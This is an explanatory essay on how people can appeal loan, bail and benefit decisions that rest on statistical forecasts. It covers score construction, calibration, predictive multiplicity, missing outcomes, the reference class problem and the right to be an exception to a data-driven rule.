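# Appealing decisions that rest on forecasts about individuals

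## Forecasts, stated criteria and appeals

A forecast-based decision is a decision about a person that depends on an estimate of what that person will do, need or achieve. Judges consult such estimates when they set bail, banks when they grant credit, and public agencies when they allocate care. Many refusals still rest instead on a stated criterion, a condition that the decision-maker publishes in advance and that a person either meets or does not, such as an income limit. People usually have a formal right to appeal either kind of refusal, but appeals against forecasts tend to be harder.

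A woman applies for a loan from a lender that publishes a minimum income of £25,000 a year. The lender finds that she earns £23,400 and refuses her. Suppose instead that the lender has no minimum income and uses a statistical model, which estimates her chance of defaulting within two years at 24%. The lender refuses everyone above 20%, so it refuses her.

She has plenty to argue against the income refusal. She can produce payslips for a weekend job the lender missed, which pays £1,800 a year and puts her over the minimum. She can point out that the minimum refers to pay before tax and that the lender looked at pay after tax. She can complain that an income minimum is a crude test for someone who pays no rent. If a manager had the power to waive the minimum, she can ask why he didn't. All of these arguments start from a rule she can read and from facts about her life that already exist.

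The 24% forecast is harder to challenge. A payslip can't refute it, because it concerns the next two years. If she insists that she will repay, the lender can agree that she probably will, since a 24% chance of default is a 76% chance of no default. She can't prove it by repaying, because the lender has refused her the loan (the problem of missing outcomes). She can check the data about her, if she can find out which data the lender used, and she can ask why the cutoff is 20%. To go any further, she needs to know where the 24% came from.

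### How a score is made

A score is the number a model gives a person, and building one starts with past cases. Commercial scoring methods are mostly confidential, but the US Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) documents the choices its staff made in building a score. They took the credit records of 301,536 randomly chosen people as of June 2003 and looked at the same people again in December 2004. They had to exclude anyone whose record was too thin or inactive to score, which was more likely for Black people, young people and residents of poorer areas. A single bank works with far fewer cases. *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's manual for bank examiners, gives a normal minimum of 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. The modeller has to guess how the rejected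 applicants would have repaid.

The modeller must then choose the target, which is the outcome the model will learn to forecast. If that outcome is default, the modeller has to define it. The Federal Reserve's staff counted a person as bad if, within 18 months, any of their accounts fell 90 days behind or ended in bankruptcy, repossession, write-off or debt collection. They excluded people with middling records, such as a worst lapse of 60 days, from the fitting, which left 200,437 people. The staff thought a 24-month window would be better, because it evens out seasonal borrowing, but used 18 months because Congress had set them a deadline. A lender that counts 60 days as default, or that waits three years, will give the same person a different score.

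The inputs are the recorded facts about a person that the model uses to compute the score. Here the staff used 312 ready-made summaries that TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, sells to model builders, such as the age of a person's oldest account. Banks that score application forms may also use time at the present address, time with the current employer, or occupation, but American law does not allow race as an input.

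Fitting is the step in which a computer works out how much each input should count. In the Federal Reserve's procedure, the computer tried every way of cutting an input into two ranges, kept the cut that best separated good payers from bad ones, and continued cutting as long as the differences were statistically significant. A cut might separate people whose oldest account is three years old or less from people with older accounts, who default less often. The staff then used a regression to select useful inputs from the 312, one at a time. They did all this separately for people with two accounts or fewer, people with a serious blemish on the record, and everyone else. On a typical scorecard, each range earns a number of points, and an applicant's points add up to her score.

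Nobody decided how many points an applicant should lose for having a three-year-old account. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* identifies this as the main break with older practice. People who write a rule by hand argue about which criteria matter and how much, whereas people who train a model argue only about the target, if anything, and derive the weights from data. Somebody at the lender chose the £25,000 minimum and could presumably be asked for reasons. The only justification for the weights behind the 24% is that they forecast the target well.

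A raw score only ranks people. To turn it into a probability, the lender adjusts the scores to match the default rates it has observed. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 24% of the people who score 24% default. Calibration is desirable, but it describes a group. A perfectly calibrated model can still give no indication of which 24 of a hundred applicants with her score will default. Another equally accurate model might put her probability at 17%, a disagreement known as predictive multiplicity.

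The bank's management sets the cut-off, the score beyond which the decision goes against the person. According to the FDIC, managers weigh the extra revenue from approving more people against the extra losses. If a lender earns $g$ on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $l$ on a default, a borrower whose chance of default is $p$ is worth accepting when $(1-p)g > pl$, that is, when $p < g/(g+l)$. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan breaks even at a 20% chance of default, while a rival that loses three times as much breaks even at 25% and would lend to our applicant on the same score. Banks also move the cut-off when a model starts to perform less well, because that is often the easiest way to keep losses on target, so the same application could be accepted in March and refused in June.

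Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, write the resulting decision as a comparison of two numbers. Adapted to the loan, the lender refuses if

$$\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau,$$

where $\tilde{x}$ stands for the facts that the lender has on file, $\hat{p}$ for the fitted model and $\tau$ for the cut-off; here, 0.24 > 0.20. The notation is worth a second look. The tilde is there because the file may differ from the truth about her, and the hat because the model only estimates her chance of default. The cut-off has no such mark, since there is no true value for it to miss. Freiesleben and colleagues call setting it an ethical decision: whoever sets it decides how many people who would have repaid the lender may turn away.

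A credit-reporting company supplied the inputs behind the refusal, a modeller chose the cases and the target, and managers set the cutoff. The modeller may work for an outside vendor, and the FDIC notes that vendors sometimes will not share their key formulas even with the bank. The employee who signs the refusal letter may therefore be unable to explain the 24%, even if they want to.

### What an appeal does

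To contest a decision is to argue that it was wrong and that the decision-maker should reverse it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) calls this ability backward-looking because it aims to change a past decision. Recourse is forward-looking, since it takes the present refusal as correct and concerns what a person could change about herself to do better next time. In *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), Lyons, Velloso and Miller insist that an explanation is not enough without a way to challenge the decision and a process for reviewing it. *Designing for Contestation* (2019), by the same three researchers, describes how Australian administrative law supplies both. The agency gives notice of its decision and of how to seek review. The person can ask for a statement of reasons, which should contain the findings of fact, the evidence behind them and the reasoning.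 The agency usually reconsiders the matter itself before any outside body does.

The person can then appeal on one of four grounds. The simplest is that the facts are wrong, as when the lender overlooked the weekend job. This ground has some of the strongest legal protection. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required states to offer welfare recipients a hearing before cutting off their payments. Those recipients were disputing the state's findings of fact. A federal court in California stressed this in *Yee-Litt v. Richardson* (1973), and concluded that *Goldberg* had not settled the case before it.

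A person may instead accept the facts and argue that the decision-maker misapplied the rule, for example by testing after-tax pay against a before-tax minimum. Software can repeat this kind of mistake across many cases. Programmers who translate a policy into code end up deciding what its vague parts mean.

Or she may argue that the rule is bad. She accepts that she earns less than £25,000 and that the rule excludes her, but objects to having such a minimum at all. She is challenging whoever wrote the rule, and if she wins, everyone else just under the minimum benefits too.

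The remaining ground for appeal is misuse of discretion. For example, the manager could have waived the minimum but refused because he disliked her, or never considered waiving it. Decisions that rest on forecasts can be appealed on this ground too, because an official can misuse a sound prediction.

How much any of these helps her depends on who hears the appeal. A merits appeal decides the case afresh. In Australia, the Administrative Review Council's *What decisions should be subject to merit review?* (1999) defines merits review as a process in which someone other than the original decision-maker reconsiders the facts, law and policy and determines "the correct and preferable decision". The Administrative Review Tribunal, which opened in October 2024, also considers new information and can substitute its own decision. If the lender were a government agency, the woman would want to present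 her payslips in this kind of appeal.

A review of lawfulness is much narrower. *Judicial review*, a public guide from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary for England and Wales, explains that the judge examines how a public body reached its decision and does not substitute a "correct" one. The body may make the same decision again if it does so lawfully. A judge can overturn a decision for bias, for failure to hear someone who had a right to be heard, or for irrationality, though the Institute for Government, a British think tank, describes irrationality as a very high bar that claimants rarely clear. Payslips are therefore of little help in this kind of review. A person whose real complaint is the policy may still prefer a judge, because a merits reviewer is likely to follow an entrenched policy even if it is unlawful, according to AustLII's *Challenging administrative decisions*.

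These routes are for challenging decisions by public bodies. A private lender's customer usually has to start with the lender's complaints department, though European data protection law gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions.

Forecasts fit awkwardly into either kind of hearing. A tribunal that decides afresh must itself judge whether the woman will default. It can run the same model again, but it will get 24% again unless an input was wrong, a worry that Lyons and her colleagues raise about algorithmic review. Or it can rely on its own impression of her, but then it must give the lender a reason to trust that impression over a calibrated model. A judge who reviews only lawfulness has less to do, since a lender that ran its model properly and held everyone to the same cut-off has followed its procedure.

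### Where forecasts decide

Bail is the best-documented setting. Dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which forecasts whether a defendant will miss a court date, be arrested again, or be arrested for a violent offence before trial. *How the PSA Works*, published by APPR, the initiative that helps courts adopt the tool, lists its nine inputs, including age, pending charges and earlier failures to appear. The tool converts points for these inputs into two scores from 1 to 6 and a warning flag for violence, and local officials draw up a matrix that links the scores to conditions of release. The tool's developers started with 1.5 million past cases but could use only about half, partly because courts had kept some of the defendants in jail. Courts use the tool routinely. In Cascade County alone, the Montana Office of Court Administrator (2026) counted 471 completed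 assessments in felony cases in 2025. The judge makes the decision, and APPR's *Guide to Pretrial Advancement Readiness* says that judges may depart from the scores.

In credit, FICO scores, the best known in the United States, rank people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on payments in the next 24 months. Lenders make the decisions, and they differ in how much they rely on the score. Some have an employee review applicants who score near the cut-off, while others decide by the score alone.

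Exam grades are an unusual case because a grade normally records what a student has done. In 2020, authorities in the United Kingdom cancelled the summer exams because of the pandemic. In England, they estimated the grades students would have achieved, largely from each school's past results and teachers' rankings of their pupils. The regulator, Ofqual, designed the estimation model, and the exam boards issued the grades.

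Decisions about public benefits often involve no forecast, because software applies the published eligibility rules. Agencies need a forecast when they have to estimate need, such as how much care a person requires. The outcome used to represent need can be a poor measure of it. The textbook chapter describes how an American health system chose patients for extra care by their predicted costs. This underestimated how much Black patients would benefit, because they had cost less to treat than equally sick white patients. The inputs can also be wrong. When Arkansas assessed sick people for state-paid carers, one assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems. Agencies usually base decisions like these on a form that a nurse or caseworker has filled in.

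Most decisions in these settings are probably assisted, meaning that a model supplies a number and a person signs the decision. Bail certainly works this way, and credit is the most likely exception. The signature matters for an appeal because the person who signs could have decided otherwise, and a defendant can ask why she did not. Her signature does not show whether his score was right. A person judged by a stated criterion can argue that the facts are wrong, that the official misapplied the rule, that the rule is bad, or that someone misused their discretion. Which of these grounds remain available when a forecast replaces the criterion?

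## What it means for a forecast about one person to be wrong

An appeal needs an error that someone can show, such as a mismatch between a lender's income figure and an applicant's payslips. In her TED talk *Beware the Power of Prediction*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that applicants can challenge a lender who is wrong about whether they meet a loan requirement, because that is a verifiable fact, but that they cannot contest a prediction. Her claim is too strong, because some errors in a forecast can be shown, but it does hold for the most natural complaint, "I would have repaid."

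If 100 loan applicants each have a predicted default risk of 24%, and the predictions are right on average, about 76 would repay and 24 would default. If the lender earns 1 unit on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default, lending to all of them would earn 76 and lose 96, so refusing the whole group makes business sense. It also turns away about 76 people who would have repaid. Any applicant can claim to be one of the 76, and most who do will be right, but the score doesn't distinguish them from the other 24. Some of the 24 don't know they will default, because they haven't yet lost the job that will make them do so. If the lender had instead misread the incomes of 76 people, each of them could win an appeal by showing a payslip.

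Whether the lender has made 76 mistakes or none therefore depends on what counts as a mistake, and a person who appeals has to make clear which meaning they are relying on.

### Three decisions to compare

Freiesleben and colleagues separate these senses by defining three decisions. Write $y = 1$ if the applicant would default and $y = 0$ if she would repay, and let a decision of 1 mean refusal and 0 mean approval. Then

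$$d^* = y, \qquad d(x) = \mathbf{1}[\,p(x) > \tau\,], \qquad \hat{d}(\tilde{x}) = \mathbf{1}[\,\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau\,],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

The decision $d^*$ matches the true outcome, so the lender refuses exactly the people who would default. Freiesleben and colleagues call it normatively correct, meaning only that it fulfils the lender's own aim of lending to people who repay. The decision $d(x)$ is the one the applicant's inputs warrant, where $x$ is the true facts about her and $p(x)$ is the real probability of default given those facts. The decision $\hat{d}(\tilde{x})$ is the one the lender actually made, using its file on her and its fitted model.

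An appeal can argue that the actual decision, the warranted decision and the true outcome differ from one another. Suppose the lender's file leaves out the applicant's weekend job, and adding it lowers the model's forecast of default from 24% to 18%, below the cut-off. The actual decision then differs from the warranted one. The same is true if the file is correct but the model overestimates her risk, because people with her inputs really default 17% of the time. If she says "I would have repaid", she is claiming that the actual decision differs from the true outcome. A difference between the warranted decision and the true outcome is the hardest to appeal. In that case the file and the model are both right, her probability of default really is 24%, and she would have repaid anyway. The lender accepted some errors of this kind when it set the cut-off. She can object to the cut-off, or she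 can bring overruling evidence, meaning facts the model never used, which changes what the evidence as a whole warrants.

An appeal body should ask what the evidence warranted, since it can't sensibly ask what will happen. Suppose the lender refuses the woman because its file omits the weekend job, and six months later she falls ill and would have defaulted. The refusal matched the outcome by luck. She should still win an appeal heard on the day of the refusal, because on the correct facts the lender's own policy was to approve her. Freiesleben and colleagues describe the opposite case, an applicant whose every known circumstance points to default but who will later win the lottery and repay. The refusal was wrong about the outcome, but no one could have shown this without foreseeing the future, so it seems unreasonable to blame the lender.

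It is also hard to establish what the evidence warranted. The probability $p(x)$ is the default rate among people with exactly her inputs, and if the model uses dozens of inputs, few past borrowers share all of them, so nobody can find the rate simply by counting defaults. Only the actual decision, of the three, is on record, so she has to compare it with an estimate.

There may be no true outcome to estimate. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) allows that a refused person's outcome may exist but be hidden, or may arise only if the decision-maker accepts her and otherwise be undefined. The first possibility fits a medical diagnosis, since a patient has the disease whether or not anyone tests for it. It fits a loan less well, because a refused applicant has no loan to repay, and whether she would repay one depends partly on its terms. Bail terms may also affect the outcome.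 Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, cite evidence that setting a higher bail amount can itself make a defendant more likely to reoffend. A claim about what he would have done therefore has to specify how the court would have treated him.

### How a refusal removes the evidence

Suppose a risk tool scores two defendants as likely to miss court, and the judge releases one and detains the other. The released man attends every hearing. His attendance doesn't refute a probability, but he can cite it to the next judge, and researchers can count his case when they check the tool. Guards bring the detained man to every hearing, so nobody will ever learn whether he would have come on his own.

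*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) measures how badly detention distorts the data on failure to appear. In its 90,732 Pennsylvania cases from 2016 to mid-2020, about 3.8% of defendants failed to appear. The rate was 0.01% among defendants whom judges had denied bail, and those few had typically escaped or died. It was 0.7% among people who could have left jail by paying bail but hadn't paid in full. A model trained on these records without correcting for detention would learn to predict that the defendants who worried judges most will almost always appear.

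Modellers therefore have to decide what to do with the detained cases, and Steging and Zbiegień compared five options:

- Keep the records as they are, which assumes that detained people would have appeared anyway.
- Count every detained person as a failure to appear, which assumes that the judges were always right.
- Drop the detained cases, which assumes that judges detained people more or less at random.
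- Drop them but give extra weight to released people who resemble them, which assumes that the data capture everything that influenced the judges.
- Give each detained person the outcome of the most similar released people, which assumes that the modeller knows what counts as similar.

No one can verify any of these assumptions. The two methods that dropped the detained cases gave almost identical forecasts, but the others gave clearly different ones, and the choice of method changed the forecasts more than the choice among three types of model did. Comparing accuracy could not show which method was best. Outcomes were known only for people who were released, and on those cases every combination of method and model scored about 10 or 11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

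This matters for an appeal because a defendant's score may depend partly on failures to appear that never happened. Steging and Zbiegień point out that nobody can check such a failure, and that the defendant can't show what would have happened. His position is odder than that of someone with an error in his own file, because the invented events are in other people's files.

A refused loan produces no repayment record, rather than a misleading one. Lenders guess how refused applicants would have repaid from how accepted applicants did, a method called reject inference. Jonathan Crook and John Banasik tested its central assumption in 2004 and found that it held only under narrow conditions, according to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), a paper about a parallel problem in trading. Unlike the detained man, our applicant can borrow from a rival with a 25% cut-off, repay, and return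 with a record, but that record would be of a different loan on different terms and would come too late for this appeal.

A refusal can even make the forecast behind it look correct. In the podcast interview *Prophecy*, Véliz and Green (2026) discuss a job applicant whom one company's software rates as unemployable. Other companies use much the same software or data, so they reject him too, and the first company can then cite his unemployment as proof that its forecast was accurate. The example is hypothetical, and it works only if the forecast is about whether he finds work anywhere. Hiring tools may predict something else. Wang and colleagues, for example, list the target of HireVue, a well-known tool, as job success after joining a firm. A rejected applicant is missing from the data on that measure. In both cases, he has no way to prove the software wrong.

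### When equally good models disagree

A loan applicant can't observe her own future, but she might be able to find out how much the forecast depends on the modeller's choices. Some of these choices follow from knowledge of lending, some are conventions, and some are arbitrary, such as the random number that starts the fitting. Different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but make different forecasts for the same person, which is called predictive multiplicity. The forecasts can differ enough to put her on opposite sides of the cut-off.

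Freiesleben and colleagues turn it into a bound on error. Suppose the lender could just as well have ended up with any of a large set of models, all products of the same procedure and all good enough to use. Then

$$P\big(\hat{d}(x) \neq d(x)\big) \;\geq\; \min\big\{P(\hat{d}(x)=1),\; P(\hat{d}(x)=0)\big\},$$

where the probability is over which model the procedure happens to produce. In words, the chance of getting a model that decides her case wrongly is at least as large as the share of models in the minority.

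Suppose that 4 of 10 equally good models would approve an applicant and 6 would refuse her. If her inputs warrant approval, the 6 refusing models are wrong, and if they warrant refusal, the 4 approving models are wrong. Either way, at least 40% of the models are wrong about her case.

She has shown that the procedure is unreliable for someone like her, but the theorem doesn't show that there is at least a 40% chance that *this refusal* was wrong. If refusal was warranted, the mistaken models are the four that favoured her, and the lender decided correctly. Given that she was refused, the chance that the refusal was wrong is either 0 or 1, depending on which case holds, and the bound doesn't establish which. If each model is more likely than not to be right about her, a six-to-four split even counts slightly in favour of refusal.

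The bound also depends on conditions that an appeal body would have to check. Her inputs must be correct. If the file omits the weekend job, all ten models will share the mistake, and comparing them won't reveal it. The lender must also have no good reason to prefer its model to the others. If she has a short credit history, a lender that chose its model because it forecasts better for people with short histories, and can prove it, has such a reason. A lender that chose its model for a tiny gain in accuracy on one test sample probably doesn't. Ten models are also a small sample of the possible ones. With 4 approvals out of 10, a standard 95% interval for the true share of approving models runs from about 12% to 74%.

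Freiesleben and colleagues list predictive multiplicity among the kinds of evidence that warrant reversing a decision, but the two patterns they distinguish suggest that it is weaker evidence than that. In one, the forecasts of an applicant's risk barely differ and fall close to the cut-off, say between 19% and 21%. She is a borderline case, as someone will be under any cut-off. In the other, the forecasts range from 8% to 45%, which means that past cases are a poor guide to her, and a reviewer who gathers more information could do a lot of good. The reviewer may not learn much in the borderline case, but a mistake there is also cheap for the lender. At a true risk of 21%, it would expect to lose only a twentieth of what it earns on a good loan.

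The best evidence on how often similarly accurate models disagree about a person in a working system comes from Catalonia, where prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to forecast whether inmates will reoffend. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, used records of about 17,500 releases to build 78 alternative scoring models of similar accuracy. The models weighted the inputs quite differently, yet two models picked at random agreed on 91% of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. They disagreed mostly about people close to the cut-off. Such disagreement may therefore affect a minority of appeals, although the figures come from one system, and Singh and Castillo note that restrictions on their models may have raised the agreement.

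They then tried reversing decisions automatically by giving each inmate the lowest risk score that any of the models produces. They call this a "built-in appeal" because it grants what a successful objection would have won. Among people released in 2019, the policy wrongly flagged 28% of those who did not reoffend, compared with 43% for a typical single model. It missed 31% of those who did reoffend, compared with 17% for the single model. Overall accuracy rose from 65% to 71%.

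An appeals officer at a lender shouldn't expect the same gain. More than half of the people in the training data had reoffended, compared with 29% in the test data, partly because the researchers couldn't yet confirm that recently released people hadn't reoffended. Models trained on such data overestimate risk, so almost any shift towards leniency would make them more accurate. The rule also becomes more lenient as models are added, because a thousand models are more likely than ten to include one that approves the applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues guard against searching for a favourable model by requiring a random sample, drawn without regard to the individual's inputs. Singh and Castillo defend the policy for punitive decisions by citing the criminal-law principle that doubt should favour the accused. Lending has no such principle, so disagreement between models is a good reason to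 review her case again, more closely if the forecasts vary widely, but it isn't enough to justify approving the loan.

### How well anyone can forecast a life

How often forecasts miss the outcome depends on how predictable people are. The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, published in 2020. Hundreds of researchers used survey data on American children from birth to age 9 to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and whether the household had suffered material hardship. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that the challenge covered more than 4,200 families and drew 160 models, all of which performed poorly. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes how the forecasts clustered around the average and barely distinguished one child from another. The best entries were only modestly more accurate than a regression with four variables chosen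 by an expert.

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, expanded the test from six outcomes to 484 from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. They measured accuracy by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts no better than giving everyone the average. The median was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than the average. The median gain over a regression with a single variable was only 0.01. Some outcomes were much easier to forecast, including a teenager's height (0.62) and household income (0.53).

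These results don't transfer directly to lending. A lender forecasts two years ahead from detailed repayment records, which is probably easier than forecasting six years ahead from interviews, and Cantrell and colleagues had data on only 2,121 families. But more data doesn't solve the problem. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026), 147 researchers competed to predict which Dutch residents would have a child between 2021 and 2023, and some could use government registers covering the whole population. The best register model identified 64% of the people who had a child, but only 55% of the people it predicted would have a child did. The best model from a survey of 1,382 people did better, largely because the survey asked people whether they wanted children. Accuracy on the registers barely improved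 beyond about 100,000 training cases.

Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the failure was due to chance. They simulated conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure in an artificial population and estimated how well a model could do if only those events were random. On a score that combines the share of parents a model finds with the share of its picks that are right, where 1 is perfect, the ceiling for the registers was between 0.88 and 0.96. The best register model scored 0.59. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from other causes, such as imperfect data and methods or kinds of chance that the simulation left out. Better forecasts are possible, perhaps with newer methods. In *LifeSentence*, for example, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a large language model on life histories written as text. In the Dutch contest, though, a language model and another model designed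 for life histories both scored 0.57, just below the older method that won.

In the contest, the five best register models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child. If ten models all reject our applicant, the lower bound on error from multiplicity is zero, but all ten may still be wrong about her. For *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) interviewed 40 of the families from the American study. They concluded that people should expect such failures in many tasks of this kind, even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

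### Whether a calibrated forecast can be wrong

The lender can reply that it claimed only that about 24% of people with the applicant's score default, and that if this is true, the forecast is not wrong, whatever she goes on to do. Pointing out that 76 in 100 such people would have repaid only repeats the forecast. On this view, she can dispute only the cut-off.

The argument is right that a single repayment can't refute a 24% forecast and that low predictability doesn't make a forecast false. But it depends on the 24% being accurate for people with her score, and lenders can be wrong about that. A forecast that is calibrated in one place may not be calibrated in another. For example, the PSA, the American bail tool, was developed using cases from about 300 jurisdictions, but Wang and colleagues report that some places using it have rates of violent reoffending more than ten times lower than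 in those cases. The thresholds for detention are badly miscalibrated there, and courts detain too many people.

A lender's claim about default risk is harder to check for the people it refuses, because it doesn't see whether they would have repaid. If it refuses everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, it has no outcomes for people at 24%, except perhaps from a time when the cut-off was higher or from exceptions that employees made. Without such records, "24% of people like you default" is an extrapolation from people who scored lower, with reject inference to fill in the rest. The lender may be right, but it can't present its calibration at that score as an observed fact.

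Two calibrated models can also give different forecasts for the same borrower. A model that relies on the age of her oldest account might place her among people who default 24% of the time, while one that relies on her years with the same employer might place her among people who default 17% of the time. Both figures can be accurate, and they lead to opposite decisions. Calibration is therefore a reason to trust a lender's figures over a large number of loans, but a much weaker reason to think that 24% is the right number for her.

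But suppose her file is correct, equally good models all put her near 24%, past loans confirm the default rate at that score, and she has no further facts to offer. Then the objection succeeds, and she cannot point to an error in the forecast. She can still challenge the cut-off, for example by showing that the lender loses less on a default than it assumed. If that argument raises the cut-off from 20% to 25%, everyone else who scores between those figures also qualifies.

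## Being judged by what similar people did

Our applicant may have something relevant to add that is in neither her file nor the model. Before she moved in with her sister last year, she rented a flat for nine years and paid on time every month. The lender's model has no input for rent, so she looks like anyone else who opened a first credit account three years ago. Her rent history can't change her 24%, which is the rate at which people with the same recorded inputs defaulted. A person deciding the case could take it into account. As Cen and Raghavan (2022) point out in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, a judge who learns that a defendant has dependents can revise her view of him, whereas most data-driven rules can use only the inputs their designers gave them.

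A loan applicant might complain that the lender judged her by what strangers did, or that it ignored her rent. People tend to make these complaints together, but a lender has a good answer to the first and often a poor answer to the second.

### One person, many groups

Anyone who judges a person by what similar people did has to decide who counts as similar. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and the reference class is the group whose record supplies the probability. In the standard statement of the problem, from 1949, Hans Reichenbach pointed out that one person belongs to many groups and that different groups yield different probabilities. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) formalizes the case where a person belongs to two groups, neither group contains the other, and the outcome is more common in one of them. The groups' rates then don't give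 her an unambiguous probability.

Our applicant belongs to two groups with different default rates. People with credit histories as short as hers default 24% of the time, and people with jobs as steady as hers default 17% of the time. Both rates can be accurate, since the lender could have counted 240 defaults among 1,000 past borrowers with short histories and 170 among 1,000 with steady jobs.

*From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* quotes Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest group for which suitable statistics exist. The lender could therefore look only at borrowers with both a short history and a steady job. It would have to count their defaults, because it can't work out their default rate from the other two figures. If there are 50 of them and 8 defaulted, the rate is 16%, which is below the cut-off. But with only 50 people, a standard 95% interval for the true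 rate runs from about 7% to 29%, which is compatible with either decision. If the lender also includes only those who live with a sister, it may have three people left. Cen and Raghavan describe the same trade-off in medicine, where adding a patient's height and weight for every year of life leaves fewer past patients to compare her with. Each extra fact makes the group more like the person being judged and usually makes its rate less certain.

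A model with dozens of inputs pools information across overlapping groups, but the modeller still decides which traits count. Stern (2010) writes in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* that, in medicine, valid methods using different risk factors can give the same patient very different risk estimates. He traces criticism of the idea that each person has a single true risk back to 1866.

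*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem", because forecasters can choose a method that guarantees calibration on whichever sets of people interest them. That is a good answer for a lender, which cares about its loans as a whole, but it doesn't help an applicant who wants to know why the lender should judge them by people with short credit histories rather than people with steady jobs. Calibration doesn't settle which group to use. Some people defend it because it makes a score mean the same thing for everyone who receives it. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) replies that this presumes a solution to the reference class problem, and that anyone who had the solution could look up each person's rate and wouldn't need calibration for this purpose.

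The choice of group isn't arbitrary, though, because data on a group can show that a model's forecasts are wrong. Nobody can measure one person's probability, but *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out that anyone with the data can measure the average outcome in a large group, and that a model must be wrong if its average forecast for the group is different. If long-term tenants with short credit histories default 12% of the time and the model's forecasts for them average 22%, the model is wrong about a group that includes her. This would be a strong argument on appeal if anyone had recorded which borrowers were long-term tenants, but she would still be asking the lender to judge her by what other people did.

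### The gatecrasher

Lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about whether a statistic about a group can justify a decision against one of its members. In *The Probable and the Provable*, Cohen (1977) imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can testify whether a spectator called A paid or climbed the fence. The probability that he didn't pay is 50.1%. Civil courts decide on the balance of probabilities, so the organisers seem entitled to collect the admission money from A, and by the same reasoning from all 1,000 spectators, even though they admit that 499 had already paid.

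Cohen thought this absurd, and blamed the assumption that legal proof works like mathematical probability, in which the chances of the two sides must add up to 1. He preferred to ask how strong a case each side had made. On that test the organisers have hardly any case against A in particular. Cohen found support in a 1940 remark by a Massachusetts judge that the greater number of coloured cars than black ones isn't enough to find that an undescribed new car is coloured.

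Ross surveys later explanations in *Recent Work on the Proof Paradox*. One is that the evidence against A isn't sensitive to the truth, since it would be the same if he had paid. David Enoch and his co-authors add that a court that accepted such evidence would give spectators no reason to pay, because they would lose whether or not they paid. Martin Smith asks whether an error would call for an explanation. If a witness testified that A climbed the fence but A had paid, someone must have lied or made a mistake. If the only evidence is the head count, the error needs no explanation, because 499 people paid and A was one of them.

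Smith's test explains much of the difference between a payslip and a score. If the applicant's payslip shows £1,800 that she never earned, an appeal can look for the mistake or forgery behind it. But if she would have repaid despite her score of 24%, nothing has gone wrong for an appeal to look for.

The comparison is imperfect because the organisers accuse A of something he has already done, whereas the lender accuses the applicant of nothing and doesn't have to prove that she will default. If it had to prove this, it would be forced to lend to everyone with less than a 50% chance of default, and it would soon go out of business. Bail is closer to the rodeo because a court that detains a defendant on a forecast takes away his liberty. In one respect, the rodeo is a better analogy for forecasts than for trials. *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* (2021) objects that real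 litigation doesn't start with a person and a question about whether he did some loosely specified thing. A lender, however, does start with a particular applicant and asks what she will do.

Courts also accept bare statistics in some cases. Ross describes British rulings that hold employers responsible for a worker's asbestos disease because they raised the worker's risk, even though nobody can show which exposure caused the illness. Some American courts have divided liability for a harmful drug among its manufacturers by market share. In *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, Ross argues that refusing to use statistics in such cases can be a serious injustice to the people harmed. Those workers and patients couldn't have obtained better evidence, whereas the rodeo organisers could have issued tickets and a lender can usually ask an applicant about her rent.

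### Treating people as individuals

Some critics object to using statistics about other people even when nothing better is available. Ross quotes David Wasserman's complaint that relying on them "ignores the defendant's capacity to diverge from his associates or from his past". This objection also applies to judging people by their own records. On Wasserman's view, a lender would wrong people by refusing them credit because they had missed payments, which few people believe.

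Cen and Raghavan defend a more modest claim, a right to be an exception to a data-driven rule. Their legal model is *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences and required courts to consider the individual offender's character and record. Under the proposed right, a decision-maker may not presume that an accurate rule suits the person in front of it. Before imposing a harm, it must take care to rule out that she is an exception, and the greater the harm, the more care it must take. Cen and Raghavan name three considerations:

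- Individualization is how much relevant information about the person the rule uses.
- Uncertainty is how much doubt remains, including doubt that no further information could remove.
- Harm is what the decision would do to the person.

They illustrate the role of uncertainty with an official who might confine a newborn for life because of a forecast that the child will commit murder. Even with every fact available at birth, the official would have far too little certainty to justify the harm.

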